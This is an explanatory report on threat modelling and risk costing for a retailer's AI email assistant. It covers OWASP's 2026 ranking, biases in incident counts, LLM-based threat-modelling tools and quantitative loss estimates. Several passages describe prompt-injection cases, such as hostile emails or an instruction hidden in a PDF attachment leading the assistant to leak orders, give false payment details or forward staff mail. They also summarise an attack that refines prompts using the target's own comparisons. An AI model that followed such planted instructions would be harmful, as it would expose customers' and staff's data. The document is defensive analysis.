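| 5 | A tampered package copies the supplier's access key and customers' emails | Software update | Emails and supplier account | Privacy breach and fraudulent use | A tampered installation tool compromised a Binance engineer's computer |
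| 6 | Code in a reply runs when an employee views it | Model's output | Staff accounts | Attacker acts as an employee | Microsoft research on agent software |
| 7 | The model mistakes a blank tracking page for a lost parcel | Courier's website | Refund money | Refund for a delivered table | Reasoning from the design; staff can test it |
| 8 | One email keeps the assistant searching | Incoming email | Computing budget | Large bill or no service | Cost calculation |

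Threats 4 to 7 belong to categories that all three methods missed in the study: excessive agency, supply chain, improper output handling and misinformation. The group also considered listing exposure of the system prompt, but decided against it because it had moved the refund limit into the tool and nothing left in the prompt would do harm if a customer published it. This decision is worth recording because someone may later add a password to the prompt.

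The evidence column separates attacks that someone has carried out from ones that the group has only reasoned about. It doesn't give the likelihood at this retailer, which depends on the system. Severity also depends on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* scores wasting a model's computation as more severe in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges, which is also true of this furniture shop because anyone can email it.

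### Could a language model write the inventory?

The retailer could give the diagram to a chatbot instead of holding the meeting. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a chatbot can help. The researchers used two practice applications whose makers had deliberately included security flaws, so they knew what there was to find. They gave diagrams and descriptions of each application to ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, and to Microsoft's older STRIDE tool.

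ThreMoLIA's threats covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, while those from Microsoft's tool covered 39. In one application, an imitation bank, ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in the AI customer support and Microsoft's tool covered none.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards ThreMoLIA. Its result for the bank, 58 of 63 flaws covered, combined two runs with different prompts. The better run alone covered 54. The researchers also didn't penalise threats that matched no flaw, although these add to what users have to read. A tool that listed every imaginable threat would therefore get a perfect score.

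LLM-based tools do less well in comparisons with human experts. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, evaluated 56 threat models from six tools and found the tools especially weak at finding the threats that experts find. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested LLMs on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs suggested some plausible threats that weren't among the known ones, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of an expert's.

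Models can miss how one threat leads to another. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) asked several models to classify eavesdropping on a telephone network. Almost all the answers listed only "information disclosure" and omitted the tampering that the stolen information would make possible. At the retailer, a thief who obtained a customer's order number could use it to pose as that customer and change the delivery address.

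Models also produce false information. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found made-up STRIDE categories, nonexistent references, and explanations that contradicted the model's own answer. Verreydt and colleagues give the example of a tool that listed the logging of login attempts as a threat, although it is a control. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes another automated tool, acknowledges that its models may produce threats that don't apply to the system.

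Grofsky (2025) generated more than 8,000 threats with a tool called AegisShield and reports an 85.4% success rate in matching them to techniques in ATT&CK. This rate doesn't measure whether the threats apply to a particular system, because a threat can match a well-known technique and still concern a database that the company doesn't have.

People may not notice when a language model suggests a false threat. In a pilot with 41 participants, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) found that groups with advice from a language model accepted more false threats. Everyone who received this advice took the model's first answer. The best current models are well ahead of those in these studies. Experienced staff might also do better, since many participants were new to security, but most of the retailer's staff are new to it too.

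The group should therefore write its own list first, then ask a model for threats the list is missing. The group can reject any suggestion whose entry point and asset nobody can find on the diagram. This check takes a few minutes per threat and removes most of the invented ones, but it can't reveal a threat that both the people and the model overlooked.

### Testing the list by attacking the system

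In red teaming, authorised testers try to make a system fail before a real attacker does. For threat 1, a tester would email the assistant from an ordinary account and try to obtain somebody else's order. The retailer should use a test copy with fictitious customers, because a successful attack on the live assistant would disclose a real person's address.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack success rate can change from one session to the next and depends on whether the attempted attacks suit the application. A thousand standard requests for dangerous chemistry would reveal little about the threats to a system that handles refunds. The review also finds that manual testing is slow and costly and automation works best alongside human judgement.

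Testing can show whether a control helped. *STRIDE-AI* reports that its framework cut the success rate of attacks on a chatbot from 80% to 15%. Even at 15%, an attacker who can keep trying would probably still get through.

The retailer can't rely on other people's tests for most of its controls. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, identified 660 pairs, each matching an attack with a safeguard meant to address it. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard in only 278 of the pairs, or 42.1%, and it gave strong coverage in 32 of those. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), which surveys 66 studies, argues that listing threats needs to be combined with systematic testing.

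A failed attack is weak evidence that a threat doesn't apply, since another tester might have found better wording. Some threats are also hard to test from outside. Sending the assistant hostile emails can't show whether a future software update will contain malicious code, so threat 5 stays on the list however well the assistant performs.

Red teaming is most useful for the inventory when it finds something unexpected. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a PDF attached to a complaint, and the assistant follows it. The diagram left out attachments because the engineer believed the software ignored them. The retailer now has to record the new threat, correct the diagram, and check every element the attachment passes through for threats.

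## How well do the published lists match what goes wrong?

The furniture retailer's staff checked their threat inventory against OWASP's list of ten risks, so a threat missing from that list could also be missing from their inventory. Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks only by asking practitioners which ones mattered most. For the edition released on 3 August 2026, it also counted past incidents, which makes it possible to compare what security staff worry about with what people have reported going wrong.

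### How OWASP made its 2026 ranking

According to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. These sorted 6,639 of the records, and the other 1,075 (14%) had too little detail to sort.

The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a consensus and didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn it. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry "by a tier" where votes and incidents differed widely. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

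| Category | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 | −1 |
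| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Unbounded consumption rose further than any other risk on the list, although Invicti says excessive agency rose the most. Votes and incidents both supported the rise of excessive agency, but *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Mend.io, 2026) attributes the rise of unbounded consumption to practitioners, who had begun to see the cost on their invoices. Its rise is therefore poor evidence of a surge in incidents.

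A fall in rank doesn't show that a risk has shrunk, either. Ten categories share ten places, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created a tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling dropped because the risks above it became more urgent.

### How could a vote and a count produce this order?

The obvious way to combine the two is to average the ranks. If v is a category's rank in the vote and c is its rank by number of incidents, then

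combined rank = 0.75v + 0.25c

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but the incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten. If it ranked twelfth by incidents, the weighted average of its ranks would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures, so its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. Prompt injection could have stayed ahead only by ranking fourth or better by incidents, so OWASP can't have used a weighted average of the ranks.

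It might have averaged scores instead, which, unlike ranks, preserve the size of a lead. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale of 0 to 100, that prompt injection scored 95 in the vote and 5 for incidents, while disclosure scored 65 and 80. With the vote weighted at three-quarters and incidents at one-quarter, prompt injection would come first, with 72.5 to disclosure's 68.75. It would stay first as long as its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit in incidents.

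The leaders' remark about tiers suggests another method, in which they ordered the categories by votes and then moved an entry a step or so where the incident data differed strongly from the votes. They may also have used their own judgement. Invicti says prompt injection kept the top spot mainly because of the project's explanation for its low incident count, but ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every position. Both give the weights but no formula, as do Mend.io and *OWASP LLM Top 10* (Respan, 2026), which comes from a company that sells AI testing software.

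Without the formula, nobody can work out how much the incidents moved any particular entry. The ranking is still the informed opinion of hundreds of people who do this work, but "25% incident data" refers to a weight in the calculation and doesn't mean that a quarter of each entry's position rests on evidence.

The incidents can also no longer serve as an independent check on the final list, because the incident records helped set its ranking and some agreement between the two is therefore guaranteed. In a September announcement from OWASP (2026), Wilson described the project as testing practitioners' expertise against thousands of real-world incidents. That fairly describes the comparison of the vote with the records, but not the final list.

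### What counts as an incident

Vulnerability databases list software flaws so that suppliers can fix them and customers can update, and some of those flaws were found by researchers and never exploited. If OWASP counted such entries, some of its "incidents" had no victim. EchoLeak, which researchers only demonstrated, would be one example.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset maintained by emmanuelgjr, lists 7,725 "real-world and research incidents". The total is close to OWASP's, but that doesn't show that OWASP used this dataset. The dataset mixes actual breaches with published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and the findings of authorised testers. Its sources also include two testing tools, with one entry for each kind of attack that the tools can try. Adding ten new tests to one of these tools could therefore add ten "incidents" to the dataset, even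 if no attack had taken place.

The dataset does label each entry by category, such as "real-world" or "research", so a careful user can separate them. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) makes this separation its main rule. It covers only incidents involving AI agents, and records whether a real party suffered harm separately from how the event became known. An event may be an attack in the wild, a failure with no attacker, a disclosed vulnerability or a research demonstration. The registry warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", and it does not report how many agents were in use.

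Sorting the records also adds errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The repository warns that some classifications won't match what experts would decide. On average, the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

Even a small error rate can distort the count for a rare category. Suppose 100 of OWASP's 6,639 sorted records concerned prompt injection, and the classifiers caught all of them but also mislabeled 2% of the other records as prompt injection. The count would be about 231, more than twice the true number. Missed cases could make a common problem look rare. The published accounts of OWASP's method don't give an error rate.

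### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, injection is a serious danger, and the count leaves out the attacks that companies stopped.

Some threats may cause few incidents because companies defend against them well. But OWASP tells developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, which makes it harder to believe that defences explain most of the gap. Companies could still prevent serious incidents by limiting what a model can do when an attack succeeds. If most had done that, however, we would expect few incidents of excessive agency, and the incidents supported the practitioners' concern about that category.

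Several things have to happen before an attack becomes a correctly labelled record:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share noticed × share published × share labelled correctly

The defence effect concerns only the success rate. A low value anywhere else would also produce a low count.

There may be few attempts because criminals have easier methods. The Binance hackers, for instance, got in through a fake job interview. If most thieves still work this way, prompt injection may now cause fewer losses than its rank suggests. That could change quickly as companies give models more access.

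Victims may also fail to notice that anything went wrong. An employee targeted through EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer, and a leaked order at the furniture retailer would look like any other reply to a customer.

A company that does notice has little reason to publish. It may have to tell a data protection authority that customers' details leaked, but that report doesn't create an entry in a vulnerability database. These databases also work best for a flaw in a named product that many customers share, whereas the retailer's assistant is a private combination of a rented model and the retailer's own files and tools.

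Labelling could matter as much as any of these. Prompt injection is a cause, and people who report an incident often know only the consequence. A newspaper might report that a shop's AI assistant revealed somebody's address, which a classifier would reasonably file under sensitive information disclosure. If each record gets only one label, the incident won't be counted under prompt injection, even if that was the cause.

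The classifiers may also have divided prompt injection among several categories. It ranked outside the top ten by incidents, so they must have used more than ten categories. Respan says OWASP decided not to create separate categories for several newer risks, and that it placed one of them, instructions hidden in images or audio, under prompt injection. If the classifiers counted those attacks separately, their figure for prompt injection would have been lower. None of the accounts shows whether they did.

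The following invented figures show how large the combined effect could be, even when two threats do equal harm.

| | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attempts, or chances for an error to cause harm | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that cause harm | 1% | 1% |
| Share of those that somebody notices | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those that somebody publishes | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those labelled correctly | 50% | 90% |
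| **Recorded incidents** | **5** | **72** |

Each threat causes 1,000 harmful events, but misinformation has 14 times as many records. The difference is not due to defences, because the success rates are the same.

Data on failed attacks would help to decide between these explanations. Many injection attempts with few successes in companies' logs would suggest that defences are working, while few attempts would suggest that attackers prefer other methods. Researchers could also compare companies that have strong defences with similar ones that don't. Enkrypt AI's registry helps by recording whether a safeguard was present and whether it held, but attacks that a safeguard stops completely seldom become public.

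For now, the defence effect is one reasonable guess among several. The mislabelling explanation is at least as plausible, since it follows from the overlap between categories and doesn't assume that companies are better defended than OWASP thinks.

### Misinformation and the opposite gap

Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top by number of incidents. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. The vote counted for more than the incidents, so misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh.

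Invicti thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used chatbots a few years ago. Mend.io attributes the low vote to security staff being used to looking for attackers. Both explanations suggest that the voters were wrong. But the voters may have regarded an invented returns policy as a quality problem and voted on what they considered security risks. The low vote would then reflect a disagreement about what the category means rather than a mistake about how often models are wrong.

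Wrong answers are also easy to report. A customer who receives a false returns policy has a written copy and no reason to keep it secret. Databases of AI harms exist to collect such events, while vulnerability databases seldom include them. Misinformation's rank therefore depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each kind of source, and ReversingLabs gives only the total number. Adding a second harm database would probably raise its rank, even if no model had become less accurate.

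OWASP counted incidents, not what they cost, so its count doesn't support Mend.io's claim that the incident record shows the most expensive failures have no attacker. The Binance theft and an invented returns policy would each count as one incident.

OWASP explains its two disagreements differently. It takes the large number of misinformation incidents as a sign that practitioners underestimate the risk, but the small number of prompt injections as a sign that their defences are working. Each reading may be correct, but an explanation like the defence effect could keep prompt injection in first place whatever the count, since many incidents would be taken as evidence of danger and few as evidence of strong defence. It would be fairer for the project to say in advance what number of incidents would lead it to move prompt injection down.

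The misinformation gap can help the retailer decide what to test early, even without settling who was right. Its inventory already includes the model mistaking a blank tracking page for a lost parcel, which can happen without an attack. Frequent reports of similar errors elsewhere are a good reason to test for this one early. The test is also easy, because staff only need to give the assistant some blank tracking pages.

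The votes matched the incidents on two of the top three risks. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry where the two fully match, but then says they match most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti may mean that disclosure ranked the same on both measures, and that both moved excessive agency up the list. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, also picks out excessive agency and says it "tells enterprises where to start". Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from that advice, but the advice still suits a retailer whose email tool can forward every employee's mail.

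### A list that fits every incident

Another way to test a list is to check whether every incident fits one of its categories. All 133 cases tested from the AI Incident Database fit within Huwyler's nine categories.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six categories together | 9 | 7% |

Complete coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories. A list with only two, intentional and unintentional, would also cover all 133 incidents. Labelling every incident "misuse" without reading it would have been correct 61% of the time. Sorting the incidents into the 53 narrower threats within the nine categories would have been a harder test, but Huwyler reports results only for the nine.

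A more demanding test would be to fix the categories first, then have two people independently sort the following year's incidents into them. If they often disagreed, the categories would be too vague for counting incidents. The testers could also ask whether each category would have led someone to a useful control. "Misuse" would do badly because it covers both a deepfake of a politician and a hostile email to a furniture shop, which need entirely different responses.

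Huwyler's paper also contradicts itself about its findings. In the methods section, unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures, but in the results, misuse comes first and the count for biases is described as low. The period is 2019 to 2025 in the methods section but 30 May to 17 November 2025 in the results. The detailed figures in the results are probably the ones to use, since they add up and match the paper's conclusion, but a company should be cautious about basing a budget on them.

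Huwyler suggests that biases and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes) had low counts because companies seldom disclose such failures. This warning about reporting bias is sensible and applies to the other categories too. A bank may never tell anyone that its model has slowly become worse at judging loans, whereas a deepfake of a famous person spreads because people can see it.

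Unreliable outputs ranked second in Huwyler's results, which is consistent with OWASP's finding on misinformation. This may not be independent support, because both studies may have used the same harm database and so share its biases. Huwyler's 81 cases of misuse don't contradict OWASP's low count for prompt injection, because his misuse category covers much more than prompt injection.

### Threats that ATLAS left out

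Incident records can show which listed threats are common, but they are a poor way to find unlisted ones. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (December 2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues searched for threats missing from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. They used a group of programs built on ChatGPT-4o to extract the attackers' methods, the weaknesses involved and the stage of development affected from more than 300 scientific articles.

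The 93 distinct threats came from research papers (55), cases in ATLAS (26) and the AI Incident Database (12). Those described as missing from ATLAS included copying commercial language models through their public interfaces, leaks of memorised data, and a newer method of improving attacks by using the target's own judgement.

In that newer method, the attacker shows the model alternatives and asks it to compare them. The attacker keeps the version the answers favour, changes it slightly and asks again. This attack needs only text replies, whereas many older automated attacks need the probability of each token, which products often hide. Foundjem and colleagues say that larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable to it, because their comparisons give the attacker more information. A company that dismissed automated attacks because its assistant returns only text has reason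 to reconsider.

The search shows that ATLAS was incomplete, but not by how much. More than half of the 93 threats came from research papers, which demonstrate that an attack is possible but not that criminals use it. Whether a threat counts as missing also depends on how finely the catalogue divides its entries. For example, a new way of copying a commercial model could count as a new threat or as a variation on model extraction. Any list of gaps goes out of date as MITRE updates the catalogue.

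A person also needs to check the extracted details. The paper's introduction gives GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mostly for images, but GPT-2 is a language model with a different design. This error doesn't invalidate the search, but an expert should catch errors like it before a threat enters an inventory.

Research papers and incident reports are more useful together than either is alone, because they have opposite weaknesses. Research papers often describe attacks before criminals adopt them, but many of those attacks are never used outside the laboratory. Incident reports describe events that mattered to somebody, but they usually come too late to help the first victim. The retailer might use research to find out what could happen to its assistant, and incident reports to check whether it has already happened to similar companies.

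### What a count can say about danger

A single well-documented incident shows that an attack is possible outside a laboratory. The retailer can use the account to learn how the attacker got in and check whether its own assistant has the same weakness. These details are often more useful than the total number of incidents, because they can change a design.

An absence of incidents proves much less. Suppose that n similar assistants each ran for a year, all their owners would have noticed and reported a successful attack, and none did. The owners could then be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a successful attack on any one assistant was below about

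3 / n

With 300 assistants, the limit would be about 1% a year. An empty search of a public database isn't enough to calculate this limit, because these databases don't provide n and we can't assume that every owner would notice and report an incident.

Growing totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index cited by Globaia, a science-communication organisation. But by 2025 more people used AI, more companies sold it and more journalists wrote about it. If the number of users had grown tenfold, a rise from 100 incidents to 362 would be a fall of nearly two-thirds per user. The larger total still means that more people reported harm, which matters to anyone who has to help them.

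Counts also don't measure severity, so they aren't enough to rank threats by expected loss. For example, if 50 wrong answers cost the retailer €20 each and one leak of its order database cost €500,000, a list ranked by frequency would put the wrong answers first, even though they cost only €1,000 in total.

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by using its own records. It knows how many emails the assistant handled, so it can calculate the number of wrong refunds per thousand emails, and it can include attempts that its tools blocked. It still has to look for attacks that staff missed, perhaps by having someone compare a random sample of replies with the orders they mention. The retailer would learn more about wrong refunds from checking a few hundred of its own assistant's replies than from OWASP's 6,639 sorted records. This check would reveal very little about the risk of a rare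 theft of the whole database, so the retailer will have to judge that risk from the system's design and from what has happened to other companies.

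## How does a list of threats become a mitigation plan?

The furniture retailer's inventory lists eight threats to its email assistant. To turn the list into a plan, staff must rate each threat, decide how to respond, choose any controls needed, name an owner and record the risk that will remain. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, an IBM Research paper, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) call risk taxonomies a first stepping stone. They write that an organisation only has to document a risk it accepts, but needs a mitigation policy for a risk it can't accept.

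*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) lists four ways to handle a risk: reduce, avoid, transfer or accept it. The retailer can reduce a risk with a control, or avoid it by giving up the activity that creates it, such as letting the assistant answer questions about payment. It can transfer part of the cost to an insurer or a supplier. It can also accept the risk, which makes sense when a control would cost more than the harm. The refund tool can pay out no more than €50 per refund, so if blank tracking pages lead the assistant to wrongly refund 20 customers a year, the retailer loses at most €1,000 a year and might reasonably accept the risk.

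Each decision needs an owner who can pay for the control or switch the function off, because an engineer who can do neither can only report the problem to someone else.

### Rating threats by colour

Many organisations rate threats on a matrix of likelihood and harm, often called a heatmap. The retailer's might look like this:

| | Harm under €5,000 | Harm of €5,000 to €50,000 | Harm over €50,000 |
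|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Amber | Red | Red |
| Between once a year and once in ten years | Green | Amber | Red |
| Less than once in ten years | Green | Green | Amber |

The categories are so wide that a threat in the middle square would be amber whether it cost an average of €500 or €50,000 a year.

The colours can also put threats in the wrong order. A loss of €55,000 every nine years is red and averages about €6,100 a year. A loss of €400,000 every 11 years is amber but averages about €36,400 a year, roughly six times as much.

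Huwyler cites research that found risk matrices arbitrary and inconsistent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that ratings of high, medium and low depend on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to track small changes. Even a leak that went from happening once every eight years to once every two would stay in the same row of the matrix.

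A matrix is still a quick way to sort a long list, especially if its rows and columns have numbers on them. But it gives each threat a colour, which the retailer can't compare with the price of a control.

### Expected yearly loss

For that it needs the expected yearly loss, which is the number of events a year times the loss per event. The loss should include more than the immediate damage. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, counts direct costs, repairs, regulatory penalties and harm to reputation. Here are three threats from the retailer's inventory, with invented figures:

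| Threat | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger makes the assistant disclose another customer's order | 0.25 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| 2. Planted text makes the assistant give false payment details | 0.2 | €75,000 | €15,000 |
| 4. A hostile email makes the assistant forward staff mail | 0.02 | €250,000 | €5,000 |

The first two threats would be red in the matrix and the third amber. The table ranks them in the same order but also shows that the first threat costs, on average, four times as much as the third.

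Staff must agree on what counts as an event before they estimate how often it happens. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the same harm can look improbable for one interaction with an AI system and probable over a year. If the assistant answers 1,000 emails a day and one answer in 100,000 discloses something it shouldn't, an engineer might call the fault very rare. The retailer would still average between three and four disclosures a year, with a 97% chance of at least one.

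### Simulating a year

The three threats together cost the retailer an average of €40,000 a year, but the loss in any single year would rarely be close to that. If the events happen independently, the retailer has a 62.5% chance of losing nothing in a given year. In most other years it would lose at least €75,000.

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how much a year's losses could vary. A program draws a number of events for each threat in a simulated year, draws a loss for each event and adds up the losses. It repeats this thousands of times. The estimates can be ranges, so people don't need to know the exact figures. In ThreatFinderAI, the threat-modelling tool by von der Assen and colleagues, an expert gives lowest and highest values for the frequency and the loss, along with a level of confidence. The tool allows for losses above the expert's highest value, because operational losses sometimes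 far exceed what people expect.

ThreatFinderAI calls the median loss across its simulated years the "expected loss". This could mislead the retailer, because the median here is zero while the average is €40,000.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes two measures that say more about bad years. Value at risk at 95% is the loss that 95% of years don't exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst years, here the worst 5%. The retailer's example is simple enough to calculate exactly if each event always costs the same amount:

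| | All three threats | Without threat 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | €40,000 | €35,000 |
| Value at risk, 95% | €155,000 | €155,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | €228,000 | €176,000 |

Threat 4 is the most expensive event on the list, but removing it doesn't change the value at risk because it happens in only about 2% of years. A manager who looked only at value at risk would see no benefit in preventing it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, warns that Monte Carlo simulations tend to give too little weight to rare, severe events. Expected shortfall partly corrects for this.

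Assuming independence may also be too optimistic, because an attacker who gets the assistant to disclose an order might try the staff mailboxes the same afternoon.

### Two controls, one budget

Suppose the retailer has €10,000 a year to spend on controls and is considering two, each costing €8,000 a year to build and maintain. It could restrict the order lookup to the verified sender's own orders, which would cut disclosures from once every four years to once every 20 years. Or it could replace the ready-made email tool with one that can only reply from the customer service address, which would prevent nine out of ten cases of forwarded staff mail.

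The benefit of a control is the fall in expected loss across all the threats it affects. If f and L are the frequency and loss of each threat before the control, and f′ and L′ are the same quantities afterwards, then

benefit = Σ (f · L − f′ · L′)

| | Restricted order lookup | Reply-only email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit with the original estimates | €16,000 | €4,500 |
| Benefit if staff mail is at risk ten times as often | €16,000 | €45,000 |
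| Yearly cost | €8,000 | €8,000 |

With the original estimates, the order lookup is clearly the better choice, and the new email tool isn't worth its price. But the retailer guessed that an attacker would get staff mail forwarded only once every 50 years. If the true figure is once every five years, the retailer has bought the wrong control, because the email tool prevents nearly three times as much loss as the order lookup.

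An error of that size is easy to make when the event has never happened at the company. But the manager only needs to judge whether the attack would succeed more than about once every 14 years, because above that rate the email tool is the better purchase. People who can't decide between once every 40 years and once every 60 may still agree that the attack would succeed less often than once every 14.

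The remaining €2,000 could pay for a tester to try the attack on a copy of the assistant before the retailer commits the other €8,000. If the tester got the assistant to forward staff mail within a day or two, an estimate of once every 50 years would be hard to defend, since anyone can email the assistant. A failed attempt would be less conclusive, and neither result would show how many criminals are likely to try.

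### One control, several threats

The comparison so far undervalues the narrower email tool because it counts only one threat. Threat 5 in the inventory, a tampered software package that copies emails, could use the assistant's account to read every mailbox the account can open. Suppose this would happen once every ten years and cost €150,000 with access to all staff mail, but €50,000 with access to one mailbox. The narrower tool would save another €10,000 a year by reducing the damage, although the package would be just as likely to arrive.

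With the original estimates, its total benefit is then €14,500, close to the order lookup's €16,000. It would now be the better purchase if staff mail were at risk more often than about once every 37 years, so the original estimate of once every 50 years would only have to be slightly wrong.

Narrower permissions often address several threats at once because many attacks end in the same few actions. For example, a tool that cannot change a delivery address after dispatch prevents late changes caused by a note a courier planted, a thief using a customer's hijacked mailbox, or a model that confused two orders. A filter for hostile instructions might catch the note but would probably miss the other two.

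Staff can't always add the benefits of separate controls. If one control prevents 80% of an attack's successes and another prevents half of the remainder, the pair prevents 90%. Adding 80% and 50% would give 130%, so staff should calculate the second control's benefit from the risk left by the first.

### Where do the estimates come from?

Huwyler's workflow for costing threats starts with an examination of the system's design to judge how exposed it is. The user then picks the relevant threats from his taxonomy and writes a scenario for each. Next comes calibration, in which experts and past records supply ranges for frequency and loss, and controls appear as reductions in either one. The last step sets a financial reserve, for which he suggests value at risk at 95%. (He announces six steps but lists five.)

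The retailer's reserve would be €155,000, nearly four times its average yearly loss, and a small company may have trouble finding that much. In his paper on returns from AI investment, Huwyler also recommends reserving 10–15% of the AI operating budget for problems that nobody modelled. For an assistant that costs €60,000 a year to run, that would be €6,000 to €9,000, which wouldn't pay for one serious incident.

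There is little evidence that these methods can predict how often an incident will occur or how large the loss will be, which is what the retailer most needs to know. Huwyler used 133 incidents to test whether his categories fit, but he did not test predictions of frequency or loss. When historical data is missing, he recommends threat modelling, industry benchmarks and expert judgement. Public incident counts are a poor substitute for that data because reporting is biased.

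Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to estimate risk when data is scarce. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects, with probabilities for how each one influences the next. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. In the diagram, the quality of AI-written language and the strength of email filtering both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

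Here is a small version with invented figures. One phishing email in five is well written. The filter lets through 40% of the well-written ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, and employees open 30% and 10% respectively of those that arrive. The share of all phishing emails that somebody opens is

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3.2%

If AI raises the well-written share to four in five, the result is 9.8%, about three times as high. The retailer can also use the calculation to decide which estimates to improve. Doubling the opening rate for clumsy emails would hardly change the 9.8%, so the retailer needn't spend much time refining that rate.

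Experts can supply the probabilities at first. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each estimate by the expert's confidence, expressed as a number of observations. For example, if an expert says employees open 30% of well-written phishing emails, and staff give that estimate the weight of 20 observations, it counts as six openings out of 20. If the retailer then sends employees 80 harmless imitations and they open eight, the combined estimate is 14 out of 100, or 14%.

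Some of the inputs have experimental support. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial in which fully automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. That result could inform one probability in the network, but not the estimate of how many such emails criminals will send to a furniture shop.

The paper argues that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data, while Bayesian networks can work with little. This contrast seems overstated, since both Huwyler and von der Assen et al. use expert estimates in simulations, and a network without data also depends on experts. The advantage of a Bayesian network is that staff can see which assumption produced a result and change it when they learn something new.

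Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration and acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn AI test results into probabilities. They also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for products. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which combines structured expert panels with simulation, reports that there is too little data on actual harm to validate such models. The methods make guesses easier to inspect and compare, but there is little evidence yet that they make the guesses accurate.

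### From catalogue headings to controls

Once the retailer decides to reduce a risk, it has to find a suitable control. The appendix that maps OWASP's ten risks to outside frameworks can help. SC Media counts nine frameworks, while Cyber Security News names eight, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, MITRE's ATLAS and two NIST publications on managing AI risk. OWASP also released a separate crosswalk between industry frameworks on 1 September.

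The AI Controls Matrix leads most directly to a mitigation plan because it lists controls, whereas ATLAS lists attack techniques and MITRE's CWE, another framework in the appendix, lists software weaknesses. An engineer at the retailer could look up the controls related to excessive agency and check which ones the company already has. The mapping doesn't show how much any control would reduce the risk, so the engineer would still need an estimate like the ones above.

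NIST is developing more specific sets of controls, called overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to suit a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a NIST project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists planned overlays for five uses of AI. The overlays for assistants based on large language models and for single agents would suit the email assistant. The others cover predictive AI, groups of agents and the work of AI developers.

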